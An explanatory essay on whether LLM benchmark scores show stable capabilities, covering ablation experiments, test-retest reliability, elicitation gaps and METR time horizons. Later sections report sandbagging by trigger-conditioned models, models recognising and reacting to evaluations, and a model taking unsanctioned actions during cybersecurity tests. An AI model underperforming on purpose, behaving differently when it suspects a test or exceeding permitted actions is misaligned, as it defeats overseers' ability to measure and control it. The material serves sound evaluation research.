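
*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes model components that each handle one digit of a sum. Suppose a model is computing a sum whose answer is 386, and researchers replace the activations of its hundreds-digit component with those from a sum whose answer is 597. If the component handles only that digit, the model should now answer 586. In one such test on Llama 3 8B, the probability of the predicted mixed answer rose from 0.23% to 45.79%. A model that retrieved each answer as a whole would have no component that changed one digit by itself.

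*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) identifies a tiny set of weights involved in reciting memorised text. Ablating them in a small model almost eliminated recitation, while the model predicted other text about as well as before.

### Removing logic from a model

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the part of a model that supports simple logic. They gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed, a task on which guessing gives 50%. For example, "If the cup is red, it is full; the cup is red; so it is full" is valid, but swapping the last two statements makes it invalid.

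At each layer, a token's activations are about 4,000 numbers. Kean and Boix-Adsera searched for the fewest directions, or weighted combinations of those numbers, that could preserve the models' answers when everything else at that layer was replaced by its average. At a middle layer, two directions were enough in Qwen and one in Gemma. The researchers then replaced only those directions with their averages. The table shows the mean accuracy of the two models.

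| Logic task | Intact model | Directions removed | Only those directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| New ways of phrasing the rule | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Invented words | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

Removing the directions left factual knowledge, working memory and arithmetic essentially unchanged. Keeping only those directions reduced performance on these other tasks to chance or below. This evidence comes much closer to what the causal account requires than any correlation between benchmarks does, because the researchers changed one thing and saw the predicted scores change.

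The result is still narrow. The chosen layers are around the point where a simple classifier can first tell from the activations whether an argument is valid, so the directions may represent the model's conclusion about validity and not the process that produces it. Both interventions also affected a task with several steps of deduction, so the directions were not sufficient for longer arguments. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, which is not how people use them for hard problems.

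The layer also matters. At the last layer tested in Qwen, the directions that preserved logic controlled the choice between the answers "1" and "2". Removing them reduced accuracy to zero on factual questions with those labels but had no effect when the labels were "A" and "B". Without the second set of labels, the researchers could have mistaken a representation of the answer format for logic.

Even the comparison tasks need checking. In an early version of the multi-step task, a program could get all 800 questions right by answering "true" if the question's category appeared in the text and "false" otherwise. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one.

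### Checking a benchmark by ablation

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, applied ablation directly to benchmarks. They wrote 2,000 questions for each of ten abilities with the help of a language model, and found the weights in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for each set. They then set about 1% of the weights in certain parts of the model to zero and measured

ability impact = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (original accuracy − chance)

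An impact near 1 means a benchmark depends heavily on the ability. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, ablating quantitative reasoning lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of only 0.04. Ablating the ability to recall details from a passage lowered accuracy to 73.5%, an impact of 0.05.

Kim and colleagues conclude that labels such as "math" do not fully describe what benchmarks measure. But the small drop on GSM8K could also mean that the ablation left most of the model's quantitative reasoning intact. When they extended the ablation to all the model's weights, accuracy fell to 9.0% for quantitative reasoning and 10.2% for recall, and the model's writing became repetitive and incoherent. This shows only that a badly damaged model cannot do mathematics. A better test would compare ablations that equally harm the model's general use of language. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual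 Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends this control and varying the amount removed.

### Which attribute exists

Ablation studies also give evidence on whether reasoning is a single attribute. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons (the model's small processing units) that seemed to matter most, then overwrote those neurons' activations while the model did a different task.

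When the neurons came from one formal reasoning task, accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks fell by an average of 32.0%, compared with 3.0% on tasks from the other three areas. The researchers used only problems the models had already answered correctly, so the results don't explain why models fail.

The developer's benchmark of arithmetic and logic puzzles could therefore be valid for formal reasoning in these models but reveal little about their reasoning about people or physical objects. Even "formal reasoning" may be too broad a category. Of the neurons most important to either of two tasks from the same area, an average of only 12.9% were important to both. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), ablating a set of arithmetic features lowered a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2% but hardly affected logical deduction. The same features were also active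 during deduction, so their activity alone would have suggested that they were a general reasoning component.

These experiments change one model at a time, whereas benchmarks usually compare models. Removing a component from Qwen can show that Qwen's score depends on that component, but not that Gemma scores higher because its version of the component is better. Gemma could score higher because it reads the question more accurately or follows instructions more closely.

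### Whether models possess capabilities

Freiesleben objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He puts the burden of proof on those who say the attribute exists. In March 2026, he considered interpretability results too narrow to meet that burden, since they mostly concerned particular places, objects or operations such as addition.

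Freiesleben also considers a weaker kind of realism that identifies a capability with the behaviour itself. On that view, reasoning exists, but it cannot cause the behaviour on a test because it is that behaviour. This view leaves only a pattern of statistical relations, much like a nomological network.

A realist can reply that the two arithmetic models differed before anyone tried the new sums, and that this difference explains why one of them failed. Being able to add means having some internal process that turns the digits of any two numbers into their sum. The process need not be in one place or resemble how people add. Lin accepts the causal requirement and proposes looking for "computational analogs", which play the same role in a theory as the original construct but may work by a different mechanism.

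The experiments by Kean and Boix-Adsera and by Han and colleagues, which came after Freiesleben's paper, strengthen the realist's case for simple logic and for formal reasoning as a loose group of processes. They do not yet meet the burden of proof for reasoning as customers probably understand it, which includes planning and long arguments. If the realist is right about what validity requires, the developer should make a narrower claim for now.

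Freiesleben thinks it is too restrictive to stop talking about capabilities until researchers find their causes. He thinks such talk is justified if it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do.

### When prediction is enough

Many people use benchmarks only to predict how a model will do on other questions. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Predicting that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook takes only a small inference, and an evaluator can check by asking it some. A student who needs help with the textbook doesn't need to know whether "mathematical reasoning" causes both results.

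Such predictions depend on the relation between score and outcome staying the same. Suppose a company has tried 20 models on its invoices, and each model's accuracy was within 2 points of its score on the addition benchmark. All 20 computed their answers. The company then buys the retrieving model, expects an accuracy of 93% to 97%, and finds that almost every total is wrong. The correlation among the first 20 models was real, but the retrieving model's score had a different cause.

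A score can also stop predicting performance on other tasks when someone tries to raise it. A developer who trains a model on more of the benchmark's sums may improve its score without making it better at invoices, because the training adds stored answers. To know in advance which training would improve both, the developer needs some idea of what causes the score and the performance on invoices.

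The company can protect itself, without needing a theory of arithmetic, by testing every new model on a fresh sample of invoices. Such a test is not always possible. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. A regulator cannot wait for a series of disasters to find out how well the scores predict them, so it needs other grounds for believing that whatever raises the score would also raise the risk.

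## What a stable capability would be

Step 7 of the developer's argument is that the model keeps its reasoning capability over time and outside the test. "Stable" can mean three things here. A capability is stable over time if the model still has it next month. It is stable across conditions if the model still has it when, for example, the prompt is clumsy or there is less room to reason. It is stable across task variants if it extends to new questions of the same kind, as in the families of simple questions that Kelly and colleagues used.

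None of these guarantees the others. The program that stored 400 answers will still give the same answers on every run in ten years, but it cannot answer a new question. A model that handles every wording and every variant may disappear if its provider replaces it with a cheaper one.

### Separating noise from change

A low retest correlation can come from noise or from real change in the models. Cronbach (1947), in *Test "Reliability"*, distinguished four coefficients that were all called reliability and warned that they are not interchangeable. One is a test's hypothetical correlation with itself at a single moment. Another, the coefficient of stability, is the correlation between scores from different times.

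In what follows, stability over time means the correlation between true scores on two occasions. If the reliability is the same both times, the attenuation formula becomes

retest correlation = reliability × stability

A retest correlation of 0.72 could come from a reliability of 0.72 and no real change, from perfectly reliable scores and a stability of 0.72, or from many combinations in between. Two test occasions are not enough to tell which.

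In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third occasion makes this possible. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second occasions, and s₁₂ is the stability between them, then

r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

These are three equations with three unknowns, and solving them gives

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃

s₂₃ = r₁₃ / r₁₂

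Suppose the correlations are 0.72 between January and February, 0.72 between February and March, and 0.576 between January and March. The reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.576 = 0.90, and the stability from each month to the next is 0.576 / 0.72 = 0.80.

The method works because noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the occasions are, while real change lowers correlations more as the gap grows. If noise alone had lowered the correlations between consecutive months to 0.72, the correlation between January and March would also be 0.72. If real change alone had lowered them, the correlation between January and March would be 0.72², or about 0.52.

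Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* reports data from 74 adults in the Philippines who answered the same 19 questions about family planning before a three-day course, straight after it and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59, which would usually suggest a poor test. Heise's method gives a reliability of 0.98 and a stability of 0.60, so nearly all the disagreement would come from people learning different amounts. The 0.98 is probably too high, since it implies that a person's score would vary by only about half a question if they repeated the test, and people who guess at a few multiple-choice questions vary more than that.

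### What Heise's method assumes

The formulas assume that reliability is the same on all three occasions, that errors on different occasions are unrelated, and that a model's true score in January affects its true score in March only through its true score in February. A 1970 version by Wiley and Wiley replaces the first assumption with constant error variance, so reliability can change as the test-takers become more or less alike.

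This last assumption can easily fail for language models. Suppose some providers cut their models' reasoning budgets in February and restore them in March, so that the true scores in January and March are identical. If the reliability is 0.90 and the stability between February and either other month is 0.80, the observed scores correlate at 0.72 between adjacent months and 0.90 between January and March. Heise's formulas then give a reliability of 0.58 and a stability of 1.25 between adjacent months.

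No correlation can exceed 1, so in this case the evaluators would know something was wrong. Another of Valera's examples, an attitude scale completed by 30 students, also produced a stability above 1. Smaller violations don't produce such a warning, but *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor ones can bias the estimated reliability badly. It also shows that the estimates vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. With 20 models, chance could easily move the correlation of 0.576 to 0.50, which would give an impossible reliability of 1.04, or to 0.65, which would give 0.80.

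Evaluators of language models have a simpler option, because a model can take the same test many times in a day without remembering it. If runs on the same day give a reliability of 0.90 and the correlation between January and February is 0.72, the stability is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80. This method requires only two occasions and no assumption about how models change between them, but it doesn't account for errors shared by all the runs on one day.

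### Changes that leave the correlation at 1

*On the Stability of Psychological Measures* (Saunders, 1954) lists three visible effects of instability: changes in the average score, the spread of scores and the ranking. The table shows four models' scores in January and three possible results for June.

| Model | January | June: all lose 20 points | June: all lose half | June: A and B swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
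| A | 90 | 70 | 45 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Correlation with January | | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Absolute agreement with January | | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

If every model loses 20 points, or even half its score, the correlation is still perfect. It drops only when two models change places, which leaves the average score unchanged.

The bottom row gives a coefficient that also counts shifts in the average and the spread as disagreement. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* tested people twice on a learning task, with a long interval between tests. It reports both kinds of coefficient because group-level changes do not affect the correlation.

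The developer's claim is about the level of one model's performance, so neither coefficient is needed. If the model averages 80% over five runs in January and 60% over five runs in June on the same questions, the 20-point drop is far larger than its run-to-run noise could explain.

### When stability counts against a test

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that whether high stability over time is encouraging or discouraging depends on the theory of the construct being measured. A questionnaire about today's mood that gives the same result for months is probably measuring something other than mood. A model with no internet access should do worse each month on questions about the latest news. If it kept scoring 80%, people could probably guess the answers without following the news.

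A theory of reasoning predicts no change while the weights and conditions stay the same, but predicts that a model will solve more hard problems if it can write out more steps before answering. If the developer's model scored 80% whether it could write ten words or ten thousand, answering the questions would probably depend more on recall than on reasoning.

Cronbach and Meehl consider a retest after a deliberate change more powerful than one after a period in which anything might have happened. In their example, a neuropsychologist found that brain surgery disrupted patients' performance on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. He took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planning.

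### Retesting the same weights

People learn, forget and age between two tests, but a stored set of weights doesn't change. Retesting a model a year later under the same protocol is in effect the same as running the test again on the same day. The retest can reveal changes in the computers or software around the model, but the stability of the model itself is already 1 before the test.

A provider can change the service its customers use by giving the model new tools, altering its standing instructions or limiting how long it reasons. It can also update the weights without telling anyone. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* therefore advises recording the provider, model, version and date of every query.

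Further training can matter a great deal even if a model's name stays the same. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, two successive versions of Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end.

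Whether "the model" keeps its capability therefore depends on what the term means. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, so further training produces a new model. Step 7 is then almost trivially true over time, because the same weights always compute the same function. Customers usually mean the service, for which step 7 may be false. To test whether it holds for the service, evaluators should run the old and new versions on the same day under the same protocol, so that any lasting difference comes from the update.

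### Success when the model tries

Stability across conditions is a harder question because a model's score changes with its prompt, tools and budget. If a model solves a problem with one prompt but fails with another, it is unclear whether it has the capability.

If we say a model can do a task when it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, we allow for bad prompts but also count accidental success. For example, a model that follows a prompt to answer 57 to every question gets 23 + 34 right without adding anything.

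Harding and Sharadin borrow an idea from the philosophy of human abilities. A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano, because she would play if she tried. On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

Here, a model "tries" to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions. Evaluators can check this by changing the question. If the original question is 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer from 57 to 58, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should leave it at 57. A model instructed to answer 57 passes the second check but fails the first.

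To apply the analysis, evaluators run many questions under several sets of conditions and discard outputs that were not attempts at the task. They then look for a set of conditions in which the remaining attempts reliably succeed. The developer could use this procedure to exclude answers the model had memorised.

Under this analysis, a model that attempts only 20 of 500 questions and gets 19 right has a 95% success rate, even though this is weak evidence of a general ability. Harding and Sharadin accept this and advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. The analysis also requires evaluators to tell a failed attempt from no attempt, which is difficult when the output is irrelevant or confused.

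A second difficulty concerns models that never try. Suppose safety training were so effective that no prompt could get a model to produce hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. The same problem arises for a person with a severe phobia of spiders, who could pick one up if she tried but cannot bring herself to try. One proposed fix is to count only actions that are practically available, which for a language model means outputs it has a real probability of producing. Philosophers disagree about whether such fixes succeed.

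Part of a system can also have an ability that the whole system lacks. Suppose a provider adds a filter that blocks every harmful answer before it reaches the user. The model's weights can still produce such answers, but the service cannot deliver them. A customer needs to know what the service can deliver, while someone worried about theft of the weights needs to know what they can produce without the filter.

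The analysis requires only one suitable set of conditions, so a high score can establish a capability once evaluators have ruled out artefacts. But a low score may mean only that they have not yet found the right conditions.

### Elicitation gaps

A model's elicitation gap is the difference between its score in an evaluation and the score it could achieve with better elicitation. A retest with the same protocol reproduces this gap and so cannot reveal it. For example, a model that runs out of tokens on the same 60 questions in every run will fail them every time, even if it could answer some of them with a higher token limit.

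McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied this with six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier parts. The table shows the budgets for three of the benchmarks. Each budget covers everything the model reads and writes.

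| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |

Larger budgets substantially improved results on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, the computer tasks in Terminal-Bench and two sets of cybersecurity tasks. Repeated submissions improved results on all five main benchmarks. The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

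A ranking at a small token budget can be repeatable but misleading. Suppose model A scores 60% with 100,000 tokens and 62% with 10 million, while model B scores 55% and 80%. Every retest at the small budget puts A ahead. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve of score against budget, and comparing generations of models over the same wide range.

Even a curve needs interpretation, because a score can stop rising for different reasons. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may be running out of time or handling long texts poorly.

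Extra help can also make a task easier than the capability claim implies. In half of the main experiment, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct. If a question had only 20 possible answers, a program that tried each one would always succeed within 20 submissions. The study excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which would have been especially easy to solve this way. On the remaining questions, a success after many wrong submissions supports a claim about what the model can do when it can check its answers, as a programmer can by running tests, but not about what it can do without that feedback.

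The size of the gap varies between models, which complicates comparisons. *Humains-Junior* (2025) reports an exploratory test of factual accuracy in which four models, all now old, answered 100 questions with and without a standard prompt that structured their reasoning. With the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 85.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's went from 74.3% to 74.0%. The difference between the two models was 0.8 points without the prompt and 11.3 points with it.

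On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, because identical conditions can hold one model back more than another. McFadyen and colleagues instead kept the protocol the same, so that differences in the scores would come from the models. The first approach compares what the models can do, while the second compares what a customer would get by swapping one model for the other.

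Searching for the best conditions also biases the score upward. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with a true score of 80% and an independent random error of 2 points. The highest measured score will average about 84%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

It is unclear how large elicitation gaps generally are. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on some agent tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR treats its own measurements as lower bounds, even though it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the software around two models. The same paper describes a study of six models with 62,808 observations, in which such software had little effect on safety scores when the evaluation format was the same.

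Published research adds a further gap, because academics often test older models or use weaker elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that Gringras and Salahshoor audited 4,766 papers and found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of evaluation. That is about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### A definition

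A bare capability requires only one suitable set of conditions, but a stable one has to hold over a range. A model that solves logic puzzles only when the prompt contains one particular phrase is able to solve them, but not stably. This suggests the following definition:

A model has a stable capability for a kind of task if, when it tries, it reliably succeeds at tasks of that kind, including new ones, over a stated period and range of conditions.

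"Tries" has the thin sense described above, so answers that the model recalls or gets right by accident do not count. The developer would have to fill in the rest. For example, it might claim that its model will solve at least 75% of arithmetic questions and logic puzzles as hard as those in the benchmark, including new ones. This claim would apply to any clear wording and any limit of at least 10,000 tokens, until the developer announces an update. The figure is below 80% because the model must reach it even under the least favourable of these conditions. An evaluator could test every part of this claim, though not by rerunning the same 500 questions.

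### Low scores that repeat

Evaluators say a model is sandbagging when it does worse on a test than it could because it is not trying to do well. Researchers build such models to find out whether evaluators can recover the hidden capability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes models that answer correctly when the prompt contains a particular trigger and underperform when it doesn't.

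Without the trigger, such a model can score 25% on a four-option test on every run, which is what a model with no knowledge of the subject would score by guessing. Reliability does not distinguish the two models, because a lack of capability, poor elicitation and a lack of effort can all produce the same low score repeatedly.

On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the model with the trigger has the capability because under some conditions it tries and succeeds. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can use a widely used test, which is to train a copy of the model briefly on a few correct answers. If the copy's score on other questions jumps from 25% to 70%, the model probably had the capability already, because a few examples are unlikely to teach a whole subject. The evidence is stronger if the same training barely improves the score of a model known to lack the capability. If the copy's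 score stays low, the original model may still have the capability.

Ordinary models can also sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, according to a 2025 AISI report summarised in the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The report gave no evidence that they did so spontaneously, and it concerns earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned behaviour, the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

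### Tests that a model may recognise

A model can also score consistently because on every run it responds to the same signs that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

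A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that believes it may behave no differently. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, consistent behaviour whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Test results are misleading only when the model's behaviour changes because it thinks it is being tested.

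In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for a stronger sign than AISI's figure describes. It found signals inside the model linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

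A made-up example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose a model behaves safely in 99% of cases when it suspects a test and in 90% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluator's cases, the expected result is

0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 90% = 98.6%

If the model has the same suspicion in only 5% of ordinary conversations, it behaves safely in 90.5% of them. Its rate of unsafe behaviour is then about seven times as high in ordinary use as in the test, but repeating the test would show safe behaviour in about 98.6% of cases each time. Only about 40 of 1,000 test cases would show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, which is too few for a precise estimate.

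In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 took actions the tests did not allow, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being evaluated. Under either explanation, the newer models should do just as well if AISI repeats the same tests.

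Evaluators can check whether a model's performance depends on signs that it is being tested by presenting the same task with more and fewer of those signs. Psychologists have long done something similar. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies in which people answer a questionnaire after being told to tell the truth, and again after being told to impress an employer. If the scores change a lot, they are a poor guide to how people typically behave. A developer could give its model the same logic puzzle as an exam question and as part of a user's request for help with a timetable.

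### Capability and propensity

A propensity is how often a model does something under given conditions, when it could also have done something else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. One clear case would have shown that the model can take such actions. Its propensity to take them was about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

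That percentage could be very different under other test conditions, even if the model's abilities stayed the same. In this test, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses for its generally available models were off.

Training can likewise change a propensity without removing the capability. Harding and Sharadin argue that training models on human preferences mostly makes them less likely to try harmful tasks, not less able to do them. They note that a little further training, or a suitable prompt, can often bring the behaviour back. A model that refuses every harmful request on every run of a benchmark therefore has a low propensity to comply under those conditions, but it may still have the capability.

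To measure a capability, evaluators look for the conditions in which the model succeeds most often. They measure a propensity in ordinary use by averaging over the conditions users create, weighting each by how common it is.

This matters for harmless tasks too. Suppose the developer's model solves 90% of problems when it works through them step by step and 60% when it answers at once. The benchmark's prompt always asks for steps, so the model scores about 90% on every run. If it works step by step in only 30% of ordinary requests, users will get correct answers in

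0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 60% = 69%

of cases. The 90% is relevant to a customer who can rewrite the prompts, and to a regulator who wants to know what a determined user could achieve. A customer whose staff will type whatever comes to mind should expect something closer to 69%.

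## What AI evaluations claim and what evidence they give

The developer in the example offered only five scores as evidence. Published benchmarks usually come with more. In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks to see how well each article supported the claim that its benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

### What 445 benchmarks report

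The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed articles that did not fit, such as those about models' speed rather than their abilities, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists checked those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

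One specialist answered a fixed list of questions about each article, and a second specialist answered the same questions for a random 46 of them. Their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
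|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted definition. The 53.4% is a loose count, because it includes articles whose authors merely suggest that their design captures what users want.

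The last row matters most for the early steps of the developer's argument. In most of these articles, a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is larger than chance would produce, which is a problem at step 2, before the argument gets to reasoning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which also leaves a gap at step 7.

A benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, although contamination has probably raised its scores and its authors did not analyse the models' errors. They want more clarity when people extend the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Their review leaves out benchmarks that companies and evaluation groups publish themselves, which now influence many decisions about frontier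 models.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for people who design benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues start with someone who wants to draw a conclusion from an existing benchmark.

Claims based on AI evaluations can concern a criterion or a construct. They also differ in whether they concern what the evaluators measured or something else, and in whether they follow from the measurement directly or by way of a construct. For example, someone might use a model's Olympiad results to predict how well it will solve textbook linear algebra problems. They can argue directly that the two kinds of problem use some of the same techniques. They can also argue indirectly that the model must be good at mathematical reasoning, which will help with the textbook problems too. The indirect argument needs evidence both that the Olympiad results reflect mathematical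 reasoning and that this reasoning helps with textbook problems.

Salaudeen and colleagues sort validity evidence into five kinds. Content validity concerns whether the questions cover the subject, and criterion validity concerns whether scores agree with an accepted standard or predict an outcome. Construct validity includes factor structure and convergent and discriminant evidence. External validity concerns whether results hold in other settings. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores. For example, a focus on Olympiad problems might lead developers to neglect other kinds of reasoning. Claims that go further beyond what was measured need stronger evidence.

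A benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning can still support a narrower claim. However, the framework does not specify how much evidence is enough. Two evaluators could agree that a claim needs discriminant evidence but disagree about whether a correlation of 0.6 with a knowledge test is low enough.

The table applies this approach to some common claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
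| The model scores about 80% on this benchmark | Several runs under one protocol |
| It would score about 80% on similar questions | New questions, other sensible prompts and checks for leaked answers |
| It is better than a rival at such questions | The same evidence for both models, with an error bar on the difference |
| It reasons well | A definition of reasoning, agreement with different measures of it, weaker correlations with other capabilities, and experiments |
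| It will do a company's work well | Results on a sample of that work under ordinary conditions |
| It cannot do something dangerous | Failure at tasks that the danger requires, despite strong elicitation and real effort by the model |

### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI progress, and METR has published a good deal about its weaknesses. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put the horizon of leading models such as o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models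 reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The model makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

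chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when t equals H. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR would report its 80% horizon as 30 minutes.

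The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Readers often infer much more from the numbers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes social media posts claiming that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's claim is much narrower, and the seven steps support the two claims to very different degrees.

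### Repeated attempts and new tasks

The six attempts provide direct evidence for step 1. METR reports that GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of these results would therefore be the same if METR ran the tasks again. If the model succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, running 30 tasks six times each gives a success rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points for those 30 tasks. For all tasks of this kind, the standard error is about 8 points, because another 30 tasks might include more that the model always fails. NIST's AI 800-3 makes the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own tasks and accuracy on similar tasks outside it.

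METR's confidence intervals allow for this. The online course page *AI Doubling Rate* explains that they come from a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts. A computer draws families of related tasks at random, with replacement, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve to this new sample and repeats the process many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

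The intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, according to METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions, because about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. An estimate of 8 hours might therefore have an interval of 4 to 16 hours. For step 3, such an interval is much better evidence than a narrow one from rerunning the same tasks.

The bootstrap still leaves out some sources of error. For example, it does not resample the people whose times set the task lengths. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the intervals became 14% wider. Systematic errors have larger effects. If the people METR timed were all too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out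 failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, a horizon that doubles in four months still doubles in four months after the correction. But a bias that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

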